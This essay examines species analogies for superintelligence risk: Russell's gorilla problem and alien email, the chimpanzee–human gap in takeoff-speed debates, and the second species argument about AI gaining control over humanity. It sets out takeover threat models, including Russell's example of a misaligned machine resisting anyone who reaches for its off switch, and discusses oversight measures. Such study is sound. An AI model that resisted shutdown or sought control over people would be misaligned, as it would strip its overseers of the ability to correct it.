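# The gorilla problem, the chimpanzee gap and other species analogies for superintelligence risk

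## Russell's gorilla problem and the email from aliens

Species analogies are arguments about superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds people in nearly every kind of thinking that matters for getting things done. Nobody has lived alongside such a system, so people who write about its risks look for cases in which a more intelligent party met, or might meet, a less intelligent one. Gorillas and chimpanzees live in a world that humans run, and humans might one day learn that a more advanced civilization is on its way to Earth. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, made the gorilla and alien versions well known. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky have made more use of the gap between chimpanzees and humans. The comparisons usually take up a minute of a talk or a paragraph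 of a preface, and readers or listeners can easily come away with a stronger conclusion than the one argued for.

### What the gorilla problem claims

Russell sets out the gorilla problem in the fifth chapter of *Human Compatible* (2019), his book on keeping control of AI. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, "accidentally, to be sure", as Russell puts it in a passage quoted in Hemphill's review of the book. Russell then asks how gorillas feel about this. In a newspaper interview, Danny Fortson (2019) quotes his answer: "Their species has essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow." Russell adds that people do not want to end up in a similar position toward superintelligent machines. The gorilla problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains machines much more intelligent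 than they are.

The comparison predates Russell's book. Near the start of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) wrote that the fate of gorillas now "depends more on us humans" than on anything the gorillas do, and that human fate would likewise come to depend on what a machine superintelligence did. He bases this on the claim that other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans are dominant because their brains have abilities that other animals' brains lack.

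Russell turned the observation into a question about regret. Undated slides for a talk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, have Russell, in *AI: The Story So Far*, asking whether gorillas are glad they created humans, directly under a line about how hard smarter-than-human systems are to predict and control. In June 2016 the same thought opened Russell's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* in Scientific American: had gorillas accidentally created humans, the now endangered apes would probably wish they hadn't. The name came by the following spring, two years before the book. In the TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017), Russell called the difficulty of making something more intelligent than your own species "the gorilla problem", and showed a picture of gorillas holding a meeting on whether it had been a good idea. (They conclude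 that it was terrible.)

Retellings of the talk tend to omit Russell's next step, which was to restate the problem more exactly, without the apes. Russell told the audience that the only thing to do about the queasy feeling would be to stop working on AI, which Russell was not willing to do, so a more exact statement was needed. In that statement, a machine pursuing an objective that differs from what people really want will resist anyone who gets in its way, including anyone who reaches for the off switch. The Scientific American article also moves quickly from gorillas to objectives. The question of why, specifically, advanced AI is a problem comes right after the second sentence about gorillas, and the answer is again about objectives. Russell thus uses the gorillas to raise the question and a separate argument about badly chosen goals to explain why things might go wrong.

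Written out as steps, the comparison looks like this:

1. Humans became much more intelligent than gorillas.
2. Because of that, what happens to gorillas now depends mainly on what humans do.
3. A superintelligence would be much more intelligent than humans.
4. So what happens to humans would depend mainly on what the superintelligence did, unless people find some way to arrange matters differently.

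The argument depends mostly on the word "because" in the second step. Whether that "because" is justified is a question about the second species argument, the general case that AI more capable than people would leave humanity only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. The "unless" in the last step is Russell's own. *Human Compatible* goes on to propose a way of building machines that would keep people in charge, so Russell does not think humanity must end up in the gorillas' position.

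These steps include neither hostility nor extinction, though readers often add them. Humans did not come to dominate gorillas out of hatred, and most people who affect a gorilla's life have never thought about gorillas. The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom, *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, reports the comparison as one species dominating the planet and the other "at the edge of annihilation", which makes it sound like a forecast of how many humans would be left. Marcelo Gleiser (2014), a physicist who wrote about the book soon after it came out, took the comparison to be about goodwill. On his reading, gorillas survive if humans are kind to them, and people might come to depend on machines in the same way. This is closer to Bostrom's sentence, in which the key word is "depends", since a species can depend entirely on another and still flourish.

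Gorillas have lost control in the sense that humans can now decide what happens to them, whether or not they agree. Gorillas never directed their own history. Before humans arrived in force, they were at the mercy of weather, disease and predators, but none of these can make decisions. Humans can decide to clear a forest or fence it off.

### How gorillas are actually doing

Real gorillas are a better test of this than the ones at Russell's imaginary meeting, because their fortunes have both improved and worsened.

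The mountain gorilla is the conservation success. It lives in two places, the Virunga volcanoes on the borders of Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and the Bwindi forest to the north. Virunga National Park gives a world total of 1,063, based on counts of 604 animals in the Virungas and 459 in Bwindi. News outlets still report that total as if it were new. allAfrica's *Mountain Gorilla Population Rises to 1,063 Amid Calls to End Illegal Tracking* (2026) compares it with about 300 in 1990, but Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026) traces it to censuses of 2015 and 2018. Fieldwork for a newer census is finished, and a Ugandan wildlife official told Xinhua that preliminary data show further growth. The size of the recovery is also less certain than the headline suggests. The Max Planck Society's *Number of wild mountain gorillas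 exceeds 1000* reports that the Virunga population more than doubled in three decades, which is a smaller rise than the one from 300 to 1,063 but covers only one of the two populations. In *We don't know how many mountain gorillas live in the wild*, the geneticist Katerina Guschanski cautions that the totals may not be accurate. Still, all of these sources describe the numbers as rising, and in 2018 the International Union for Conservation of Nature moved the subspecies from "critically endangered" to "endangered".

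The Ugandan official attributes the rise in gorilla numbers mainly to human incentives. Tourists pay to see the gorillas, the government shares some of the money with nearby villages, and villagers who used to see gorillas as a threat now have a reason to tolerate them. The official lists the remaining dangers as diseases caught from people, fighting in eastern Congo and climate change.

The mountain gorilla's closest relative, Grauer's gorilla or the eastern lowland gorilla, is worse off. Rhein-Zeitung's *Zahl der Berggorillas in Zentral- und Ostafrika gewachsen* (2026), a German report on a study of both, ranks the two among the most threatened great apes in the world and finds signs of hope for "at least" one of them, which its headline makes clear is the mountain gorilla. For Grauer's gorillas, conservationists celebrate individual births. A female called Lulingu, released into Virunga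 National Park in 2024, had a baby in May 2026, according to Mongabay's *Reintroduced Grauer's gorilla gives birth in DRC national park* (2026). *A Twin Year for Virunga*, by the charity Berggorilla & Regenwald Direkthilfe, describes the first successful return to the wild of sanctuary-raised Grauer's gorillas, all of which had earlier been rescued.

A single gorilla can experience both kinds of outcome. Mafuko, a 22-year-old mountain gorilla, made the news in January 2026 when she gave birth to twins in Virunga. *Incredibly rare mountain gorilla twins born in Virunga* (Bittel, 2026) reports that armed people had killed her mother.

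Population figures therefore cannot settle the gorilla problem. A critic who cites the mountain gorilla's recovery shows that dependence on humans can turn out well, which Russell and Bostrom never denied, while the example of Grauer's gorilla shows that it can turn out badly. The apes had no say in either case, and a change in tourist tastes or a new war could reverse the mountain gorilla's gains even if the gorillas behaved no differently.

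Much of what humans do to gorillas is unintended, such as giving them respiratory infections or altering the plants they eat. Human power over gorillas is divided among wardens, militias, ministries, farmers and tourists, who often want opposite things. Humans control gorillas in the sense that humans could decide what happens to gorillas if they acted together. But humanity is not a single ruler with a policy, and "the superintelligence" that takes its place in the analogy may not be one either.

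Russell seems to see the limits of the comparison. Fortson objected that a vastly superior AI would hardly keep working for people, since "we're the gorillas in this scenario". In Fortson's paraphrase, Russell replied that it was a leap to assume machines would treat people as people have treated other animals.

### The email from aliens

Russell's other well-known comparison began in November 2013 with a talk at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in south London, to an audience made up mostly of retired people without scientific training. In *Human Compatible*, Russell recalls offering them five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future: everyone dies in a catastrophe, everyone lives forever, people learn to travel faster than light, a superior alien civilization visits, or people invent superintelligent AI. He picked the last because it could help bring about the good outcomes and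 prevent the catastrophe. He then asked the audience to imagine that the aliens had sent notice that they would arrive in thirty to fifty years. Russell thought "pandemonium" would be too weak a word for the reaction to such a message, but described the response to the expected arrival of superintelligent AI as "underwhelming".

The first version in print came a few months later, in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. Prompted by the release of a Hollywood film about AI, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) asked whether people would answer a superior civilization that promised to arrive in a few decades by saying, "OK, call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on". The four scientists thought this was more or less what was happening with AI, and complained that little serious research on the dangers was being done outside a handful of non-profit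 institutes.

Russell turned the message into an email for a later talk, and *Human Compatible* prints the exchange as a figure. The aliens write from an address in the constellation Canis Major to warn that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years. The United Nations sends an automatic reply: "Humanity is currently out of the office."

Russell changed the joke again in July 2023, when testifying on AI regulation before a subcommittee of the US Senate. The statement, *AI Regulation* (2023), attributes the warning to a human, Alan Turing, a founder of computer science who predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would at some point take control. Russell compared ignoring Turing to sending the aliens an out-of-office reply, but told the senators that humanity was now "back in the office" and had read the email. This withdrew part of the joke's reproach, which had always depended on how humanity was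 responding at the time. Russell also endorsed a national AI agency and third-party testing, and asked for a compulsory kill switch for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves.

The email argument relies on embarrassment. The automatic reply is obviously absurd, and if the case of AI shares whatever makes it absurd, then carrying on as normal is absurd too. Three features of the story seem to matter: the warning is credible, the aliens are superior, and preparing early helps.

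The email's credibility is the weakest of these. Aliens who announce a visit know their own plans, and nobody has comparable knowledge about AI. Turing gave reasons for expecting machines to overtake people but no definite timetable. In 2019, Fortson reported Russell's forecast that superintelligent machines would come within the next 70 or 80 years, along with his admission that it was probably wrong. The email's "thirty to fifty years" is much more definite. The argument needs only a fair chance that the aliens are coming, though, since people would hardly ignore a message from space just because its date was vague.

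The aliens' superiority is a premise of the story, and it is superiority of ability only. Russell's aliens never state their intentions, and the 2014 article describes AI as potentially "the best or worst thing to happen to humanity in history". Even friendly visitors with vastly better technology would upend economies, armies and religions, so a sensible government would want to think about that in advance.

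It is not obvious how Earth could usefully prepare in thirty years for a civilization able to cross interstellar space. Preparing for AI looks more feasible because, as Russell notes, people have some say over what AI they build.

The alien email is an argument for preparing, while the gorilla problem is about who would hold power after superintelligent AI arrives. Gorillas had no warning about humans and could have done nothing with one. A reader can accept either comparison and reject the other. For example, someone convinced that even very intelligent AI will remain an obedient tool might still want decades of planning for its effects on jobs and armies. Others might accept the gorilla comparison but see no point in preparing, because they are convinced that a superior species always wins.

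### Ng, Mars and the asteroid

Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, gave the best-known reason for leaving the email unanswered when he compared worrying about superintelligent AI to worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), an article adapted from the book, Russell interprets this to mean that the danger is too far off to worry about now.

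Russell answers with an analogy to an asteroid. If astronomers found a large one on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would propose waiting until 2068 to start work. When to begin depends on how far away the event is and how long it takes to prepare. If the impact is fifty years away and a defence takes ten years to build, people can wait forty. If nobody knows how long the defence will take, the sensible course is to begin at once, because nobody knows how much waiting is safe. The earlier slides also include the question of when people should have started to worry about climate change.

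Russell also rejects the comparison between worrying about AI risk and worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Overpopulation there sounds silly partly because no one is trying to send billions of people, whereas companies and governments are spending enormous sums to make AI more capable. Russell suggests that a fairer comparison would be a project to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe, drink or eat on arrival.

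Russell's asteroid example shows that distance alone is no reason to do nothing. Ng's remark also loses force as the danger he calls distant gets closer. But the example favors Russell, because the asteroid's path and the physics of deflecting it are known, so work done in 2019 would still be useful in 2068. A defender of Ng could accept all the arithmetic and reply that safety research done before anyone knows how the machines will be designed may not apply to them. The asteroid analogy can't answer that objection. Russell would need a research result, perhaps about objectives or off switches, that holds for machines of many designs.

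Writers use the gorillas, the aliens and the chimpanzees to support three claims: that AI will quickly surpass human ability once it gets close (speed), that greater intelligence brings control over the less intelligent (control), and that an AI with such control would use it against people (conflict). The gorilla problem is about control. In the email analogy, the arrival of superior aliens is a given, and the question is what to do before they land. Writers usually cite the chimpanzee comparison as evidence for speed.

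## The gap between chimpanzees and humans as a guide to AI progress

The case for fast AI progress starts from the small biological difference between chimpanzees and humans. Bostrom made it in a 2015 TED talk, transcribed in Amara's *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, by comparing Kanzi, a bonobo (a close cousin of the chimpanzee) who had mastered 200 symbols for words, with Ed Witten, a leading string theorist. He argued that the two have basically the same brain. Witten's is somewhat larger and may have a few extra tricks in its wiring, but these can't be very complicated, because only 250,000 generations have passed since their last common ancestor and evolution takes a long time to build complicated mechanisms. Yet these minor changes took the human line from using broken-off branches to building intercontinental missiles. Bostrom concluded that any further change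 to whatever does the thinking, such as a move from brains to computers, could have enormous consequences.

The generation count is reasonable, since it works out at 24 years per generation if the common ancestor lived about six million years ago. But the conclusion is only that a small change in design can produce a large change in ability. It includes no dates, and a small change can still take a very long time to find. Animals had brains for hundreds of millions of years before the human brain evolved.

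Bostrom also argued that AI would move through the human range of intelligence quickly because that range is narrow. He thought the scale for AI should start at zero, with all humans close together well past the mouse and the chimpanzee. Most people, he said, instead picture a scale with the village idiot at one end and Witten or Einstein at the other. He expected researchers to work for many years to reach mouse level, many more to reach chimpanzee level and more again to reach the village idiot. AI would then pass Witten "a few moments later".

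The claim that humans are far ahead of chimpanzees is separate from the claim that human ability spans a narrow range. A few lucky changes might have put humans far ahead of other apes, and people might still differ so much that AI would need decades to get from the level of the least able person to that of the most able.

### Brain size and computing power

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gave the most careful version of the chimpanzee argument. He wanted to know how much a given investment in a mind increases its intelligence, and human ancestry is one of the few sources of evidence. He puts the human brain at around four times the size of a chimpanzee's. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* gives a slightly lower figure, roughly threefold, for growth within the human lineage. But Yudkowsky thinks size explains little, and that most of the difference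 is "almost certainly algorithmic", a matter of how the brain works. Selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging an early hominid's brain fourfold had been enough to make a human, evolution would probably have produced humans much sooner.

Yudkowsky draws two conclusions from brain size. The first is that several million years of improvement did not require a hundredfold increase in hardware, which counts against any theory that each step up in intelligence needs exponentially more of it. The second comes from the brain's energy use, about a fifth of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with 19 percent of the body's energy instead of 20. If extra thinking were worth little, the brain should shrink and the body should save the energy. Hominid brains grew instead, so better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile.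 Yudkowsky also sees no sign that each improvement took evolution ten times as long as the last. An AI able to redesign itself would face the same returns to improvement but have a much better method than random mutation, so he expects it to improve very fast.

People who repeat the argument often leave out the part about algorithms. They reason that a threefold or fourfold increase in brain size turned an ape into a human, and that AI companies can easily buy four times as much computing power, so one ordinary upgrade might take AI across a comparable gap.

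AI developers have already run this experiment several times. They now train their largest models with more than a million times the computing power used for the leading image-recognition network of 2012. A factor of a million is ten quadruplings, or between twelve and thirteen triplings. But model size is a closer counterpart to brain size than training compute is. Compute depends roughly on model size multiplied by the amount of data, so if developers increase both in the same proportion, a model four times as large needs sixteen times the compute. At that rate, a millionfold increase in compute allows about five fourfold increases in model size.

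The whole run changed AI enormously, perhaps by as much as the gap between chimpanzees and humans, but no single step changed it that much. Yudkowsky's favorite candidate for a sudden jump among language models is the move from GPT-2 to GPT-3, when a group of abilities seemed to appear at once. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion, so even that jump took more than three quadruplings in size.

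This refutes the short version of the argument but leaves Yudkowsky's mostly intact, since he never attributed the human advantage to size. But if that advantage came from a better algorithm, the timing of a similar jump in AI depends on when somebody finds an equivalent, which can't be predicted from the growth of computing power. His point about hardware also looks weaker now, because AI developers have gotten much of their progress from exponentially growing compute.

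Biology may be a poor guide to how much extra hardware helps. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* quotes the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian, who thinks adding brain cells very likely brings diminishing returns, partly because larger brains use more energy and have more trouble keeping their neurons connected. Computers also need energy and wiring, but they escape some of the limits on brains. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024) points out that the human birth canal restricts the size of a baby's head, whereas developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips.

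### The argument with Hanson

The economist Robin Hanson objected to the whole method. In the debate that he and Yudkowsky began in 2008, he preferred to extrapolate from measurable growth rates. Hanson counted perhaps four earlier occasions when growth sped up sharply: the arrival of animal brains, of humans, of farming and of industry. From those, he estimated that the next transition would take a few years at most and that the economy would then double every week to month, a more cautious forecast than Yudkowsky's. He imagined the transition happening through "ems", software copies of human brains that firms could duplicate at will.

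Yudkowsky replied that copying workers leaves out the most important factor, better workers. He argued that no number of chimpanzees can match one human's intellectual output. He therefore ranked the quality of a mind's design first, its size and speed second, and the number of minds last, but admitted that he could make only qualitative predictions. Hanson answered that leaving a factor out of a model doesn't mean treating it as negligible.

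The comparison with chimpanzees supports Yudkowsky here, because a forecast based only on head counts would have missed the rise of humans. But it doesn't show how quickly better designs will arrive, and Hanson had at least some numbers on that question. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander judges that Hanson's position has become less relevant because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying. He names Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, as the person who now makes the case for gradual progress.

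### How much of the gap is culture?

Bostrom compared Kanzi, a bonobo, with Edward Witten, a university-educated physicist. Witten's work on string theory depended on writing, algebra and quantum mechanics, which other people had developed. According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, humans outdo other apes mainly because they learn from one another and build on what earlier generations knew.

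The best-known test is by Herrmann, Call and colleagues, in *Humans have evolved specialized skills of social cognition* (Science, 2007). According to *Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007), they gave a large battery of tests to 105 two-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tests were about the physical world and others about dealing with other individuals. In one social test, an experimenter showed how to get a treat out of a tube. The children copied the method, while the apes bit the tube and tried to break it. According to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, children and chimpanzees performed very similarly on the physical tasks, but the children clearly beat both ape species on the social ones. If humans were more intelligent across the board, the children should have been ahead on both.

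This striking result is less decisive than people sometimes suggest. The chimpanzees were about ten years old on average, while the children were two and a half, with most of their mental development still to come. Equal scores at that age don't show how much of the adult human advantage comes from culture and how much from later brain development. The test battery may also be too coarse to detect some real differences. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave it to 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised to find that the monkeys did about as well as apes.

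Culture and individual ability are also hard to separate. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) tested the idea that species with more chances to learn from others also evolve to be better at solving problems alone. Among zoo orangutans, they found that the more sociable Sumatran species outperformed the more solitary Bornean one. On this account, the ability to learn from others helped produce greater individual ability, so there may be no clear answer to which of the two explains the Moon landing.

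The hypothesis matters for AI because learning from others may be a threshold that a species crosses only once. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, draws on experiments suggesting why the crossing would be abrupt. If each learner has a 90 percent chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through about ten learners before someone gets it wrong. At 95 percent, it passes through about twenty. A small gain in accuracy therefore doubles how long knowledge lasts, which can let it accumulate. Language models, however, start out past this threshold because they learn from an enormous store of human writing from the first day of training. They already have the advantage that chimpanzees never got, and it is hard to see where a second one of the same kind would come from.

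Yudkowsky anticipated this objection in his 2013 paper, which grants that the returns to human intelligence might be "a mostly one-time affair" if they came from accumulating knowledge. He replies that humans may have barely crossed the threshold for doing so. People pass on knowledge slowly, by talking and writing, and every child starts again from nothing, whereas AIs could copy complete skills from one to another. He concedes that going from no accumulation to a little might matter far more than going from a little to nearly perfect, but asks why the printing press then seems to have brought such large benefits.

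He leaves the exchange there, and it seems unresolved. The cultural hypothesis makes the comparison between Kanzi and Witten much weaker evidence, because small changes in the brain no longer have to explain the missiles by themselves. But it does not rule out fast progress by AIs that share knowledge better than people can.

### Was evolution trying?

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) accepts that the jump from chimpanzees to humans happened but disputes what it implies about engineering. He argues for a slow takeoff, which he defines as one where the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This would still be very fast by normal standards. It would take longer than the months of a fast takeoff, but less than the many years most people would associate with the word "slow".

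He argues, in a passage Ngo quotes at length, that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science, technology or the accumulation of culture, so simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could go unused for millions of years. Once circumstances began to favor such abilities, they improved quickly. AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems all along, so they should pick up simple improvements as they come within reach, and usefulness should rise fairly steadily.

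In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky went through the essay line by line. He wrote that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human "brain tech" but far less than 10 percent of the human impact. Natural selection could not add very many genes in the time available, so he argued that there must be a short route from a chimpanzee's abilities to a human's much more general ones, whatever evolution was selecting for. AI researchers might come across a similar route.

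Yudkowsky's existence proof is compatible with Christiano's reason to expect developers to take the route in smaller steps. They disagree about whether a halfway version of the crucial improvement would be useful enough for someone to build and sell it first. Yudkowsky compares this to the first nuclear reactor, where an hour earlier the pile of uranium was just short of a chain reaction and had very little use.

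Ngo doubted Christiano's argument for a different reason. Researchers, like evolution, overlook improvements. They neglected neural networks for years after an influential book criticized them. Developers also leave most of the detailed design to an automatic training process that they don't understand well, and they may train for whatever is easy to measure, much as evolution selected for whatever helped an ape to breed. Ngo put 50 percent on the claim that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and 30 percent on the claim that people will keep pursuing every simple, powerful improvement to AI. If the two claims are independent, the full argument has a 15 percent chance of being right, but Ngo offered the figures only as rough guesses and still called the argument plausible.

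### How wide is the human range?

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, challenged the village idiot comparison in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015). The usual reason for thinking the human range is narrow is that human brains are so alike. Grace replied that similar objects can perform very differently when some of them are broken. In a yard full of rocket cars that look the same, some might do hundreds of miles an hour while others barely crawl because of a damaged fuel tank. Someone who is building a car from scratch and has got it up to crawling speed should not expect it to match the fast rocket cars soon afterwards, because even a slow rocket car already contains nearly all the design work of a fast one, and the home-made car does not.

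People may vary in intelligence for a similar reason. If many of the differences come from slightly harmful mutations, which keep appearing as fast as selection removes them, ability would vary however hard it was to design a better brain. Grace also points out, half-jokingly, that a dead person's brain is very similar to a living one's, yet AI passed dead-human level long ago without then quickly overtaking the living.

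One commenter suggested that computers might quickly become better examples of their own design, as a car does when a mechanic mends its fuel tank. Grace thought this unlikely, because the best AI at any moment is the best that anyone has managed to build, and it would be odd for a heavily funded field to have an excellent design but only broken copies of it. That seems right as a general rule, though developers sometimes find that an existing model can do much more with better tools or instructions.

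Grace's argument shows that the similarity of human brains is not evidence that the range of human intelligence is narrow. It doesn't establish how wide the range is, and the obvious way to find out is to watch AI progress through it.

### What happened when AI got there

MIRI cites the board game Go, in which AI took about a year to go from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Chess programs improved much more slowly. They were beating amateurs in tournaments in the late 1960s, but none beat the world champion in a match until 1997. Christiano attributes the jump in Go to a large laboratory taking over a problem that individual programmers had been working on, which would make such jumps less likely in fields where everyone is already spending heavily. In the same 2021 conversation, he predicted that AI would "move slowly through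 the human range on many tasks".

Forecasting is a good test of that prediction because it is useful, difficult and easy to score. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs regular contests between AI bots and professional forecasters, and it headlined its results for the first quarter of 2025 "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots". The professionals kept a clear lead in the next quarter, when ten of them answered 96 of the 348 questions that Metaculus set the bots. Bots also compete directly with people in the Metaculus Cup. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th of 551 in summer 2025, and one built on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet came 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026. Both finished far above the typical entrant, but they were below the middle among forecasters who answered more than three quarters of the questions, at 37th of 51 and 33rd of 54.

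ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, covers more of the human range. By October 2025, as *AI forecasting in 2026* also reports, language models already did better on it than the median member of the public. They still trailed superforecasters, people with a record of exceptional accuracy, with an error score of 0.101 against 0.081. In the summer of 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the gap had probably closed. AI therefore took at least nine months to go from the middle of the human range to the top, and somewhat longer if it had passed the public well before October. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the institute asked who was right about when AI would match superforecasters. The statistician Nate Silver had predicted 10 to 15 years and the economist Tyler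 Cowen one or two, so Cowen was much closer.

A year or so is very little time for anyone who has to plan a career or write a law, but it is much longer than a few moments. It is harder to tell whether AI will now far surpass the best forecasters, since some events are unpredictable for everybody and the best humans may already be near the limit. Go has no such limit close to human level, and AI kept improving after it passed the best players.

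Forecasting is also only one skill. An AI could match the best human forecasters and still fall short of an ordinary employee at other work, so a single position on Bostrom's train track could not describe its abilities. MIRI has in effect abandoned the single track. It now expects weak AIs to show "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills" before strong ones leave the human range altogether. Whether intelligence is one quantity also affects the claim about control, but uneven skills have a more immediate effect on speed. A takeoff driven by AI improving AI can go only as fast as the slowest skill it depends on. If models became superb programmers but stayed poor at choosing which experiments to run, the pace would still depend on how fast people could choose them.

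## Whether greater intelligence gives one species control over another

However quickly AI surpasses people, it will end up in charge of them only if greater ability brings control. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) gives a very short argument that it would at the start of his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI whose abilities are about as broad as a person's.) Its one premise is that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and its conclusion is "That's scary." Carlsmith calls this "very far from airtight logic" but often uses it when he has time for only two sentences. The premise assumes that AGIs would be more powerful, which is the point in dispute.

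Richard Ngo gave the second species argument its name in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) and set it out at more length. Ngo claims that, unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that all of the following will happen:

1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
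3. Their goals will be misaligned, meaning that they conflict with what people want.
4. The AIs will gain control of humanity's future.

In the conclusion to the same work, Ngo is most confident of the first premise, then the fourth, then the third, and least confident of the second, assuming for each that the earlier ones are true. So Ngo has more doubts about what goals AIs will have than about whether misaligned superintelligent agents could achieve theirs. But Ngo says the fourth premise depends on how fast AI develops, how well people can see what the systems are doing, how tightly developers restrict them and how well countries and companies cooperate.

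AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), written by Katja Grace and two colleagues, starts instead with the claim that when humans and other animals want the same land, humans usually get it because they are more cognitively capable. In this reconstruction, humans will lose control over the future if another "species" with superior cognitive abilities appears, and AI will be that species. It also claims that the future will then lose most of its value. That doesn't follow from the loss of control alone, because whoever took over might want good things.

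Without that addition, the case for control needs three claims: humans control other species, they do so because of their intelligence, and AI would surpass them in the same respect. The first is the hardest to dispute. Human control has limits, since people can drive a rhinoceros species to extinction but have never managed to get rid of rats. Still, AI Impacts' modest version of the claim, which concerns land, is hard to deny. Most objections are to the second claim.

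### A sample of one

Elephants are much more intelligent than moths, but nobody thinks elephants dominate moths. AI Impacts lists this as a counterargument. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the similar example of chimpanzees, which are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them.

The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* objects that anyone who argues from humans and chimpanzees to AI and humans is relying on a sample of one. Chimpanzees also live alongside leopards and lions, but they don't reshape the landscape to suit themselves, and the big cats kill them fairly often. The writer, who disclaims any expertise, knows of no general pattern in which the cleverest animal in an area controls it, and suspects that humans have crossed some threshold that no other animal has. There might be another threshold between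 people and AI, but the writer has seen no reason to be, say, 90 percent confident of it.

This rules out a general law that the smarter animal wins, but someone could defend the second species argument without one. If there is only one threshold and humans have crossed it, then a superintelligence would be across it too, and the relevant comparison would be between groups of humans. Europeans had the same kind of brains as the people they colonized, but they took control of much of the world because they had better weapons, ships and organization. An AI with advantages of that sort would not need to cross a second threshold to take control. But control of one human group over another has usually been partial and often temporary, since the losing side could learn the winners' methods. Gorillas can't learn ours. It therefore matters more whether people could learn a superintelligence's methods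 than how many thresholds there are.

### Power from culture and technology

Carlsmith, citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, notes that a single human without help or education would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* also comes up in the comments on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, where one commenter recalls his cases of European explorers who died in places where hunter-gatherers lived comfortably, and of isolated peoples who lost the skill of making complex things such as boats once their numbers fell too low. The explorers' deaths are evidence that brainpower is not the source of human control.

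The timing is also a problem for the argument. Modern humans have existed for roughly 200,000 years and have farmed for about 12,000. The writer David Chapman, quoted by another commenter, says that for most of that time humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees, and that the industrial revolution almost certainly owed nothing to an increase in innate intelligence. That probably underrates early humans, who already depended on cooking and other learned ways of preparing food. Still, humans had the same kind of brain for a very long time before they gained anything like control over other species.

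Culture is a better explanation of when humans became powerful than of why only humans did. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn engineering, even with libraries and workshops nearby. Human-like intelligence therefore seems necessary for human power, but not sufficient.

The usual reply is that AI will have culture too. Language models already learn from human writing, and Carlsmith points out that non-human agents could form groups and invent technology of their own. *How Smart Are Humans?*, another forum post, supposes that humans are only about one and a half times as intelligent as other primates and owe the rest of their lead to language. If that gain can't be repeated, AI might produce "AI geniuses, but not AI gods". A commenter on the post replies, much as Yudkowsky does, that AIs can copy knowledge outright instead of teaching it, and adds that merging two AIs' knowledge would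 probably be far easier than merging two people's.

The post agrees, and sees no plausible scenario in which unchecked AI systems would not end up with most of the power on Earth. But people have ways to check these systems if each is only somewhat cleverer than a person and the danger comes from huge numbers of them working together. People can stop them from communicating freely, ration their memory and processing time, and inspect their goals before allowing them to interact. These measures would do little against one overwhelmingly intelligent system. The commenter replies that a collective far smarter than any group of humans is just as hard to oversee. That is true once the collective exists, but people would have more chances to prevent it from forming.

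The culture objection changes the explanation of how AI could gain control over people, but not the conclusion that it could. It also shows a difference between people and gorillas. AI learns from knowledge that people have accumulated, and people can go on using that knowledge, along with whatever AI adds to it in a form they can understand.

### People who use AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, base a more optimistic view on that difference. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that power is what is at stake, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, and that people get power from technology. Modern humans are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate. In that sense they are already "superintelligent" compared with people without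 technology. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as one more tool that increases what people can do, and they see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people who use it.

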